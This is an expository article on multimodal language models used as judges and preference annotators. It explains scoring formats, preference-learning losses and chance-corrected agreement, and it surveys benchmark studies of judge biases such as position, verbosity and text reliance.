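# Biases of multimodal language models used as preference annotators and judges

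## How a multimodal model is used to judge and to label preferences

A multimodal judge is a language model that takes images, video or audio as well as text, and that researchers prompt to score or compare the outputs of other models. In published research, the judge has often been OpenAI's GPT-4o or one of Google's Gemini models. Researchers use the judge's verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Developers also use the verdicts as training labels that mark one output as better than another. A consistent bias in the judge therefore distorts the ranking of existing models and can carry over into new ones.

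Researchers first used language models to judge text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied how well chatbots grade other chatbots. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to questions about images, and *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to video and audio.

### What goes in and what comes out

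For a question about a picture, the judge receives the question, the picture, one or two answers, and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria). In an invented example, a photograph shows three oranges and a blue jug on a kitchen table, and the question is how many oranges there are. Answer A reads "Three." Answer B reads "There are four ripe oranges on the table, next to a blue ceramic jug, perhaps waiting for someone to make juice." The rubric lists accuracy, relevance and level of detail. The judge should choose A because B gets the count wrong, even though B does better on the other criteria.

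Choosing between two outputs in this way is called pair comparison. In score evaluation, the judge receives a single output and returns a number. Chen and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both use a scale from 1 to 5. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reproduces a typical scoring prompt, which tells the model to study the image, assess the response, and finish with the word "Score" and a number, so that a program can extract the number. The rubric defines each grade in words. For example, a 1 ("Poor") means the response strays far from the instruction, and a 2 ("Fair") means it follows the instruction only in part.

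Judging formats vary in ways that affect what a verdict means. Pu and colleagues let the judge answer "first", "second" or "tie". *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge score each answer in a pair instead of choosing one, and the answer with the higher score wins. Chen and colleagues also had judges rank a whole batch of answers, with no ties. The judge in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) returns a score, an error type and a written explanation. Most of these prompts tell the judge to give some reasoning before the verdict.

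Rubrics vary in how specific they are. Pu and colleagues compared asking for a verdict without criteria, supplying six general criteria, and supplying a checklist for each query. Gemini-1.5-Pro, which was also one of the five judges under test, drafted the checklists, and people picked between one and six items from each draft.

### Understanding, generation and any-to-any models

In the oranges example, the picture is part of the question and the answers are text. This is an understanding task, in which the model answers in text about an image, a video or a sound. In a generation task, the model produces the image, video or sound. For example, a user asks for a picture of three oranges, and the judge compares two pictures.

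This difference affects how a judge can be biased. On an understanding task, a judge can reach a verdict from the question and the two answers alone, so it can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. On a generation task, the prompt is almost the only text, so a judge that ignores the two pictures has almost nothing to compare, and its verdict must depend on something else, such as the order of the pictures.

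Some models do both kinds of task. *vLLM-Omni* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model any-to-any if it accepts several media and produces several. In the usual design, encoders turn images or sound into vectors that a language model can process, and decoders turn the language model's output into pixels or a waveform. Yin and colleagues point out that many such models don't produce every medium they accept. Some take in text, images and audio but produce only text and images, or only text and audio. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) is a recent any-to-any model, a single network that interprets and generates text, images and video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video but produced only video at launch, with images and audio to follow.

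A judge must be able to take in every medium it grades, but it only has to produce a verdict in text, so it need not be an any-to-any model.

### Why models replace human raters, and what the verdicts are for

Researchers still check these judges against human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. For MT-bench, a set of just 80 two-part questions, Zheng and colleagues used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to gather about 3,000 votes. Pu and colleagues add that the burden is heaviest for video and audio, where a rater has to play each clip through. Older automatic metrics cannot replace human raters on open-ended questions, because they count how many words an output shares with a reference answer, and such questions have no single reference answer. A model can grade thousands of outputs without a break and give a reason for each verdict. Model judges gained acceptance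 because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters on text more than 80 per cent of the time, excluding ties, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

Researchers and developers put the verdicts to three uses, and a bias does different harm in each.

The most familiar use is ranking models on a benchmark. *What Comes Next?* (2026) introduces Omni-StoryBench, which tests models that continue a story in several media. It uses three judge models for text, three for images, three for speech and three for the combined result, and reports the average score in each group. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but it doesn't remove a bias that all three share. If all three favour long captions, for example, the model that writes the longest captions will rank higher.

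To label preferences, a developer samples two outputs for the same prompt and has a judge pick one. The prompt then goes into a dataset as a preference pair, with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work on text in which a language model produced such labels for safety, with a written rubric as the only human guidance. Anyone who later trains on the dataset inherits the judge's choices, often without seeing how the judge made them.

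Finally, a judge can supply the reward during training. The model under training produces an output, a judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score can come directly from a prompted judge, but more often it comes from a reward model, which developers have trained on preference pairs to predict which output people (or a judge) would prefer. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several designs for multimodal reward models. One adds a small network on top of a multimodal model so that it outputs a single number. Another writes a verdict, in some versions after reasoning and in others as just "1" or "2". They chose to focus on the single-number design, largely because it needs little enough compute to run repeatedly during training.

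A judge built to evaluate models can easily be used to train them too. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* presents its judge as an evaluation tool and proposes, as future work, training models to maximise its scores. A model trained this way would probably do well on the same benchmark whether or not people found it any better.

### How a model learns from preference pairs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

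$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any image or sound in it, $y_w$ is the chosen output (w for winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for loser). The left-hand side is the probability $P$ that $y_w$ beats ($\succ$) $y_l$ given the prompt. The reward of an output $y$ is $r(x,y)$, and $e$ is the constant equal to about 2.718. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1.

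Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a network to estimate it. They adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\phi$ is the network's adjustable weights, so $r_\phi$ is the network's estimate of the reward. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Zhang and colleagues use the same loss for multimodal reward models.

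If the network gives both outputs the same reward, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the pair's loss, before averaging, is 0.69. If the chosen output's reward is higher by 2, the loss is only 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order. The formula doesn't test whether the label was right, so if a judge had marked the four-orange answer as chosen, the network would lower its loss by giving that answer the higher reward.

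Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the loss but replaces $r_\phi(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was at the start of this training. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to that copy. Each update makes chosen outputs more probable relative to rejected ones, so a judge's labels affect the final model directly.

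### Bias and random error

Bias is a consistent error in which a judge keeps favouring the same feature whatever the quality of the output. A judge can also make random errors, favouring A one day and B the next, but these tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

Chen and colleagues report examples of both instability and consistent bias. They gave two judges the same items six times and counted an item as consistent if more than half of the six verdicts were identical. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, was consistent on 67.5 per cent of pair comparisons. An early Gemini model was consistent on only 5.4 per cent of score evaluations, an instability that repeated runs expose. LLaVA, an open model, had a different fault. When a ranking prompt contained a sequence such as "ABCD", it returned that same sequence in 88.2 per cent of its responses. Repeated runs would make a judge with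 this bias look reliable.

Zheng and colleagues gave the first systematic account, in judges of text, of three biases that recur throughout this literature. All three judges they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) are now several generations old, so the paper's figures are only of historical interest, but its test designs remain more useful.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 per cent. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. The prompt had told the judges to ignore order, which suggests that an instruction is a weak remedy. The test was harsh, though, because near-identical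 answers give a judge little besides order on which to base a verdict. Zheng and colleagues instead ran both orders and declared a tie when the verdicts conflicted.

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer outputs even when their content is no better. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-4 reword the items in 23 answers that contained a numbered list, without adding any information. They placed the reworded items before the originals, so that each answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 91.3 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7 per cent.

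Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the models they tested showed it. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Self-preference was hard to isolate because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, so the results look the same whether a judge prefers the style or assesses the answer fairly.

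Multimodal judges are also prone to text reliance, which has no counterpart in text-only judging. They judge from the written question and answers while giving little weight to the image or sound. This does not necessarily favour one kind of answer, but it leads to consistent errors because some feature of the text then decides the verdict. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), Zou, Sridhar and colleagues identify the amount of detail as a likely feature. They use the term informativeness bias for a tendency to favour the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts it. In one of their cases, the question asks for a park's name, which the photograph does not show, and the judge picks the answer that supplies one. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replies that the name cannot be determined from the picture, so the error lay in its judging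 rather than its ability to read the image.

Multimodal judges can rely heavily on text and still make some use of the image. Zou and colleagues found that judges lost little accuracy when the image was missing. But *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that nearly every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when a blank image replaced the real one.

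## Studies comparing judges with human raters

The simplest way to test a multimodal judge is to show it outputs that people have already judged and count how often its verdicts match theirs. The results vary widely, even for a single judge. In studies from 2025, GPT-4o's average agreement with people across a group of tasks ranged from 30 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of task, the prompt, the choice of pairs and how the researchers calculated agreement. Agreement on individual tasks varied even more.

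### Measures of agreement

For pair comparison, most studies report accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict equals the human label:

$$P_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,j_i = h_i\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on pair $i$, and $h_i$ is the human label. The term $\mathbf{1}[\,j_i = h_i\,]$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The $o$ in $P_o$ stands for "observed".

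Measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. A judge that picks at random is right a third of the time if "tie" is one of its three options, and half the time if researchers leave out the pairs that people called ties and make it name a winner. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V's accuracy was 63.6 per cent with ties and 77.3 per cent without. Some of that difference comes from the higher random baseline, but GPT-4V also covered more of the distance between random picking and a perfect score without ties (about 55 per cent) than with them (about 45 per cent).

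For score evaluation, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (j_i-\bar{j})(h_i-\bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar{j})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar{h})^2}}$$

In this formula, $j_i$ and $h_i$ are the scores that the judge and the people gave to output $i$, and $\bar{j}$ and $\bar{h}$ are their averages. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. A constant gap between the two sets of scores does not affect it. If people give four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 although none of the scores match. This judge ranks the four outputs correctly, but a developer who used it to discard everything below 3 would keep an output that people had scored 2. Pu and colleagues therefore also report how often the two scores are identical and how many points apart they are on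 average.

Accuracy has another weakness, which is that it gives credit for luck. Suppose people consider 90 per cent of a model's outputs good. A judge that calls every output good will agree with them 90 per cent of the time without examining anything. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts what two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

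$P_e$ is the agreement one would expect from guessing. A value of 0 means that the judge did no better than that, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two common versions, Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) and Scott's pi ($\pi$), differ only in how they calculate $P_e$:

$$P_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_k^{J}\,p_k^{H} \qquad\qquad P_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \left(\frac{p_k^{J}+p_k^{H}}{2}\right)^{2}$$

The sum runs over the possible verdicts $k$, such as "good" and "bad". The judge gives verdict $k$ to a share $p_k^{J}$ of the items, and people give it to a share $p_k^{H}$. Kappa assumes that each rater guesses at their own rates, while pi assumes that both guess at the average of the two. For the judge that calls everything good, kappa is 0 and pi is slightly below 0. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the gap between them grows as the two raters' shares of each verdict move further apart.

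### A worked case: 70.8 per cent agreement and a pi of 0.41

In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) describe a benchmark of 893 requests that call for answers in text, images, audio, video, documents or a mixture of these. The models they set out to test returned little besides text, which left hardly anything to grade. They therefore checked their judge in a separate experiment, in which three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4) could call tools that generate images, audio and video.

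Gemini 3 Flash judged each output against criteria that people had written for that request. Other people marked the same outputs as correct or incorrect without seeing the criteria. To compare the two sets of verdicts, the researchers counted the judge's verdict as "correct" only if it gave the output full marks on every criterion. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8 per cent of 1,499 outputs.

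Both sides marked between 50 and 60 per cent of the outputs as correct. Taking 55 per cent as the average rate gives:

$$P_e = 0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505 \qquad\qquad \pi = \frac{0.708 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.41$$

Patel and colleagues report this value. Two raters guessing at these rates would agree on half the outputs, so the judge achieved only about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

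Correcting for chance also changes which medium looks easiest to judge. Video had the highest raw agreement, at 74.4 per cent, but its pi was only 0.31, while audio had 73.6 per cent and a pi of 0.45. The video figures imply that guessing would have produced agreement on about 63 per cent of the videos, because roughly three quarters of the verdicts on video went the same way. The verdicts on audio were more evenly split, so chance agreement was less likely. Text had 70.9 per cent raw agreement and a pi of 0.34, and images had 66.5 per cent and a pi of 0.28.

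The overall pi of 0.41 is higher than the pi for three of the four media, whose weighted average is about 0.34. Some media had mostly good outputs and others mostly bad ones, so pooling them gives the judge credit for agreeing with people about which media usually fail. That is easier than telling a good video from a bad one. For a developer who wants to compare two videos, the video pi of 0.31 is more relevant.

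The strict rule for converting the judge's marks explains little of the disagreement. When Patel and colleagues tried looser thresholds, agreement never rose above 73.2 per cent. They also read a small sample of the outputs on which the judge and the human raters disagreed. Where the judge had accepted an output that people rejected, it had sometimes made a plain error, such as taking a 30-second recording for a 20-second one. In most of these cases, though, the task was to edit an image or a video, and the judge accepted a result that was not faithful to the original, even though the original was in its prompt.

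### Early results on images

The *MLLM-as-a-Judge* study by Chen and colleagues set the pattern for later work, but it is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced every judge in it. The researchers collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, which included charts, mathematics problems and photographs to caption. Six models produced about 17,000 answers. Six of the paper's authors then judged the answers independently, instructed to ignore an answer's length, its position and the name of the model that wrote it.

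GPT-4V came closest to the human labels. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.490, compared with 0.304 for an early Gemini model. Gemini gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5 and seldom used 1 or 2, so its scores carried little information. GPT-4V did better on pairs, with the 63.6 and 77.3 per cent already mentioned, and it declared ties about as often as people did. Several other judges almost always picked a winner, which lowers their accuracy when people see no difference.

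Without ties, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 64.7 per cent on a set of science questions to 92.2 per cent on a set built around AI-generated images, so a different mix of datasets would have produced different averages. The labels came from six researchers who work on judge models. They knew what the study was about, and their preferences may differ from those of people who use chatbots.

### From text answers to video and sound

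Pu and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 any-to-any task types in *Judge Anything*. Five are understanding tasks, with questions about a text, an image, a video, a sound, or a video with sound. The other ten are generation tasks, such as turning text into video or a picture into audio. Four models responded to 100 requests of each type, and the researchers built 3,000 pairs from the 6,000 outputs, 200 per type. Ten annotators supplied the human labels. The judges were GPT-4o and four Google models. Each judged every item three times, with the order of the responses in a pair switched in some runs.

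The most quoted results are 66.55 per cent accuracy on understanding pairs and 53.37 per cent on generation pairs, both with ties. These figures are the accuracy of a majority vote among the five judges, each working through a checklist, although the paper's abstract calls them averages. The judges' plain average is lower, at about 61 and 47 per cent. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, so it probably helps less here because four of the five come from one developer. The pooled judges gave the same score as people for 42.79 per cent of understanding outputs and 30.05 per cent of generation outputs.

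Pu and colleagues conclude that the medium of the output matters more than the medium of the input, and that agreement is lower for video and audio than for text and images. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. With checklists, its score matched the human score exactly for about 42 per cent of text outputs, 38 per cent of images, 30 per cent of videos and 28 per cent of audio clips. The results for Gemini-1.5-Pro, the best judge in the study, fit less well because it agreed with the human score more often for video (roughly 50 per cent) than for images (about 44 per cent). Its figures for text and audio were about 55 and 34 per cent. The evidence for a drop is therefore stronger for audio than for video.

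Agreement varies more between individual task types than either pattern would suggest. Without any criteria, Gemini-1.5-Pro agreed with people on 88.5 per cent of pairs when the task was to turn one video into another, but on only 33.0 per cent when it was to add sound to a video. Picking at random among the three possible verdicts would give about 33 per cent. Each figure is based on 200 pairs and could easily be off by six or seven points, but the gap between them is much larger than that.

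Pu and colleagues suggest that models are best at judging tasks they can perform themselves, and that the judges were trained mostly on text and images. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test either.

#### The effect of checklists

A checklist breaks the verdict into specific points for the judge to assess first. Its effect depended on the judge and the task, as these figures from Pu and colleagues show. All figures are percentages, and those for pairs include ties.

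| Task and format | Gemini-1.5-Pro, no criteria | Gemini-1.5-Pro, checklist | GPT-4o, no criteria | GPT-4o, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, pairs | 60.5 | 70.6 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Understanding, identical scores | 37.5 | 54.6 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| Generation, pairs | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 30.3 |
| Generation, identical scores | 32.0 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 30.6 |

Gemini-1.5-Pro improved in three of the four rows and lost a point in the fourth. Its correlation with human scores on understanding tasks rose from 0.456 to 0.745. Gemini-1.5-Pro had also drafted the checklists, so they may have suited its way of evaluating responses better than GPT-4o's.

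GPT-4o's accuracy on generation pairs was 30.3 per cent, below the third expected from random picking, and it was far lower on some task types. It dropped from 52.5 to 10.5 per cent on text-to-image pairs and from 78.0 to 3.1 per cent on video-to-video pairs. Chance cannot explain accuracy that low, so GPT-4o must have been returning a particular verdict regardless of the pair. Pu and colleagues found that it chose one option disproportionately often once it had detailed criteria.

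The researchers offer two reasons. First, some criteria hardly apply to some media. It is unclear, for example, what "coherence" means for a soundtrack. When two outputs seem equal on such a criterion, people fall back on their overall impression, while judges tend to declare a tie. Second, in the cases the researchers read, GPT-4o described things that the outputs did not contain.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they asked GPT-4V to reason through three extra steps before giving its verdict. On ten of the datasets, its accuracy on pairs with ties fell from 68.3 to 56.3 per cent. Adding structure to the prompt can evidently make a judge worse, so developers who do this should measure its agreement with human raters again for each medium.

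### Harder pairs and newer judges

The studies above tested whether judges resemble people in general. A second group of benchmarks tests judges as substitutes for reward models, so each item is a preference pair and the judge has to identify the chosen output.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, all from image-understanding tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.0 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 71.5. More than half of the labels come from existing answer keys or similar records, although the benchmark is often described as a test of human preference. In a counting question, for example, the chosen answer gives the right number of objects and the rejected answer gives a wrong number. Experts labelled the pairs of long free-form answers and checked the reasoning in the knowledge and mathematics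 questions.

Only 654 pairs test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer when both answers are equally correct or equally incorrect. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on these, at 69.0 per cent, but it scored 87.2 per cent on the short questions with a known answer. The two top judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both scored 72 per cent overall, but their results differed by category. Gemini scored 94.5 per cent on pairs that test for social bias and 55.5 per cent on code, while Claude scored 76.8 and 65.1 per cent. The overall score is therefore little help in choosing a judge for programming tasks.

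Two benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench. The earlier one, introduced in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 3,725 pairs in nine tasks that cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a criterion, written in ordinary language, for deciding which output is better. Three doctoral students in computer science annotated the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.62 per cent with ties and 73.13 per cent without.

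The models again judged generated sound poorly. The six general-purpose models that accept audio compared pairs of clips made from the same text description, and their accuracy averaged 34.8 per cent with ties and 52.6 per cent without, both close to chance. All the clips came from a single generator, so the differences may have been slight, but the human annotators heard enough of a difference to agree on labels.

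The later *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models that process text, audio and visual input together. An automatic system proposed the labels and people verified them, which is cheaper than collecting human labels from scratch but lets the system influence the result. The researchers tested more than 20 models and concluded that they fall short as reward models. They sort the failures into three kinds: the judge misperceives an input, it lets one medium dominate the others, or it reads each medium correctly but fails to combine them. Scores from this benchmark cannot be compared with scores from the earlier one of the same name.

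*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of these tests. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing images, producing a sequence of text and images, and solving visual problems, sometimes with the help of drawings. The outputs come from 23 models and agents. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and both verdicts counted, so a judge that always picks the first output scores 50 per cent.

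Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 74.4 per cent on image generation, 74.9 on editing, 76.4 on mixed sequences and 79.5 on reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly scored between 66 and 75 per cent. GPT-4o averaged 59.7 per cent and was close to chance on reasoning, at 51.9. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the best multimodal models. This is a serious problem for existing benchmarks and datasets that relied on it, especially where the outputs came from strong recent models, as in this study.

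Reward models trained on human preferences beat the small general-purpose model on which several of them were built, but most did worse than a larger one. On image generation, the best reward model reached 60.2 per cent, compared with 50.4 for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 64.1 for Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger open model that the researchers had only prompted. The exception was EditReward, a reward model for image editing, which scored 67.2 per cent on edits of a single image, against 66.4 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The others may have lagged partly because several were trained on the outputs of older image generators, and newer generators make different mistakes.

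Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Each newer Google or OpenAI flagship did better on this benchmark than the one before, so current models would probably score higher than 76 per cent, though how much higher is uncertain.

### What raises or lowers a figure

The four studies from 2025 give an idea of how much GPT-4o's results depend on the test. In the rows from Pu and colleagues, the judge had no rubric or checklist.

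| Study | Pairs | Ties | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Generation | Kept | 52.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Generation and reasoning | Removed | 59.7 |
| Pu and colleagues | Understanding | Kept | 61.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Nine tasks | Kept | 64.6 |
| Pu and colleagues | Generation | Removed | 69.8 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Understanding | Removed | 71.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Nine tasks | Removed | 73.1 |
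| Pu and colleagues | Understanding | Removed | 77.6 |

Removing ties raises measured accuracy by 8 to 17 points within a single study. Removing them is reasonable when the purpose is to build preference pairs, since each pair needs a winner. But a judge that labels a new dataset will also encounter pairs of nearly equal outputs, and accuracy without ties does not measure how it handles them.

#### Disagreement among people

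Noise in human labels limits the score any judge can achieve. Suppose each annotator departs from the general view on 15 per cent of pairs. A judge that always expressed the general view would match a single annotator only 85 per cent of the time. It would match the majority vote of three annotators about 94 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. A judge's accuracy should therefore be reported alongside that of an additional human on the same items. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for text and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

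Most later benchmarks instead drop the items on which people disagree. Yasunaga and colleagues first rewrote their instructions to focus annotators on major errors and omissions, which raised the share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct from 61 to 75 per cent. They then removed every comparison on which three annotators gave three different answers or the majority saw no difference. Jin and colleagues first removed instances with unusable criteria, then discarded 15 per cent of instances because preferences conflicted.

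For the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues had three annotators rate each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale. The researchers discarded pairs whose ratings were widely spread, averaged near the middle of the scale or ended in a tie, which left about half. On the remaining pairs, the annotators agreed with one another 95.6 per cent of the time.

Hu and colleagues contrast their judges' 60 to 80 per cent with more than 90 per cent for humans. The gap is real for clear-cut pairs, but the human figure is so high partly because the researchers had already removed the pairs on which humans differed. On the full set, people would agree less often, and judges would probably do worse too, since many pairs would have no clear winner. The benchmark does not measure how a judge behaves on contested pairs, which are common in large preference datasets.

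#### Removing the pairs that judges find easy

Hu and colleagues also applied a filter with the opposite effect. Before any person saw the generation pairs, nine models judged each pair in both orders. The researchers dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90 per cent of these verdicts were for the same generation.

Suppose a judge is right on 95 per cent of easy pairs and 65 per cent of the others, and a third of all pairs are easy. Its overall accuracy is 75 per cent, and removing the easy pairs lowers that to 65 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed. The second Multimodal RewardBench has different tasks from the first, stronger models behind the outputs, and no easy generation pairs, so GPT-4o's fall from 71.5 per cent on the first to 59.7 on the second doesn't mean that it became a worse judge.

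The filter may also favor judges that were not used in it. It kept pairs on which the nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed, so some of the nine had judged each of these pairs wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro was not among the nine, so its errors did not affect which pairs were kept. This could explain a little of its lead on generation, but not its lead on reasoning, where Hu and colleagues built the pairs differently.

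#### The mix of items

Comparing two outputs from one model is harder than comparing outputs from different models, because one model's outputs tend to resemble each other. On image generation in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4 per cent of same-model pairs and 79.7 per cent of the rest. Same-model pairs make up 57.4 per cent of the benchmark. Developers often sample both outputs of a preference pair from the model they are training, so the lower figure is the better guide to how well a judge would label those pairs.

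Skipping difficult tasks can also raise a judge's average. Jin and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strongest commercial judge in the setting with ties, at 66.54 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o at 64.62 per cent. But Claude did not attempt the two audio tasks, so its average covers seven tasks while GPT-4o's covers nine. On the seven tasks that both completed, GPT-4o averages 67.8 per cent, more than Claude.

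#### Asking people whether they accept a verdict

Chen and colleagues also measured how often human annotators agreed with GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs, and report 79.3 per cent. Three annotators saw each verdict and answered yes or no to whether they agreed, rather than judging the two answers themselves. On the same ten datasets, GPT-4V's ordinary accuracy with ties was 68.3 per cent, 11 points lower.

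One innocent reason for the gap is that a person who would have called two answers equal may still find it reasonable to prefer one of them. Chen and colleagues included the question because they thought simple matching would miss such cases. But a person who has just seen a confident verdict, perhaps with an argument for it, has a reason to go along with it and must make an effort to object. The experiment can't distinguish raters who merely found the judge's preference acceptable from raters who were persuaded by it. The 68.3 per cent figure is more informative about whether a judge can replace human raters, because those raters would not have seen the judge's opinion. The same doubt about persuasion applies to any dataset in which a model proposes labels and people only confirm them.

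### Single verdicts and overall rankings

All the figures above measure item-level agreement, or agreement on single comparisons. A benchmark that ranks models needs system-level agreement, where the judge ranks the models in the same order as people do, and one kind of agreement does not guarantee the other.

A judge with higher item-level agreement with human raters can still be worse at ranking models. For example, people might prefer model A's output to model B's in 60 per cent of pairs. A judge that gets 30 per cent of the pairs wrong at random will pick A in 54 per cent of them, because some of its errors favour A and some favour B. Over a thousand pairs, this is nearly always enough to rank A first. A second judge gets only 15 per cent of the pairs wrong, but all its errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. It picks A in 45 per cent of pairs and therefore ranks B first.

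A team that uses a judge for a leaderboard can tolerate quite low item-level agreement with human raters if the errors are random, because the leaderboard averages many verdicts. Labeling preference pairs has no such averaging step, so each wrong verdict goes into the data as a wrong label.

Some studies of audio judges rely on system-level figures, which usually look better than item-level ones and are often correlations over a handful of models. If those models differ greatly in quality, almost any judge will rank them correctly, so a correlation of 0.9 shows little about how well the judge compares two models of similar quality. Other correlations are calculated across judges rather than across the models they rank. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between judges' scores on their benchmark and performance in later use when the data resembled the benchmark's own, and 0.72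 when it did not. Hu and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 between seven judges' scores on their benchmark and how well those judges pick the best of several outputs. These results support using the benchmarks to choose a judge, but they don't show which items that judge will get wrong.

### Matching people for the wrong reason

A judge can agree with people without using the evidence that people used. The clearest example is in the reasoning part of Hu and colleagues' benchmark, where some pairs set a text-only answer against one that also contained images, such as a sketch of the problem. Annotators had established which answer was correct and soundly reasoned. GPT-5 picked that answer 88.2 per cent of the time when it contained images and 38.9 per cent of the time when it was text-only. For GPT-4o the figures were about 81 and 18 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9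 points.

A judge that always chose the answer with a picture would score 100 per cent on the first group, where the illustrated answer was better, and 0 on the second, where it was worse. GPT-4o was not far from doing this. If the benchmark had contained only the first group, GPT-4o's accuracy of around 80 per cent would have made it seem a good judge of visual reasoning. The bias is visible only because Hu and colleagues included both kinds of pair and reported the results separately.

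Hu and colleagues had judges give up to nine verdicts per item and took the majority. This improved GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models by only about one point and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models. If most of the errors had been random, voting would have removed many of them. The judges mostly made the same errors each time, so repeating the judgement would not have exposed them.

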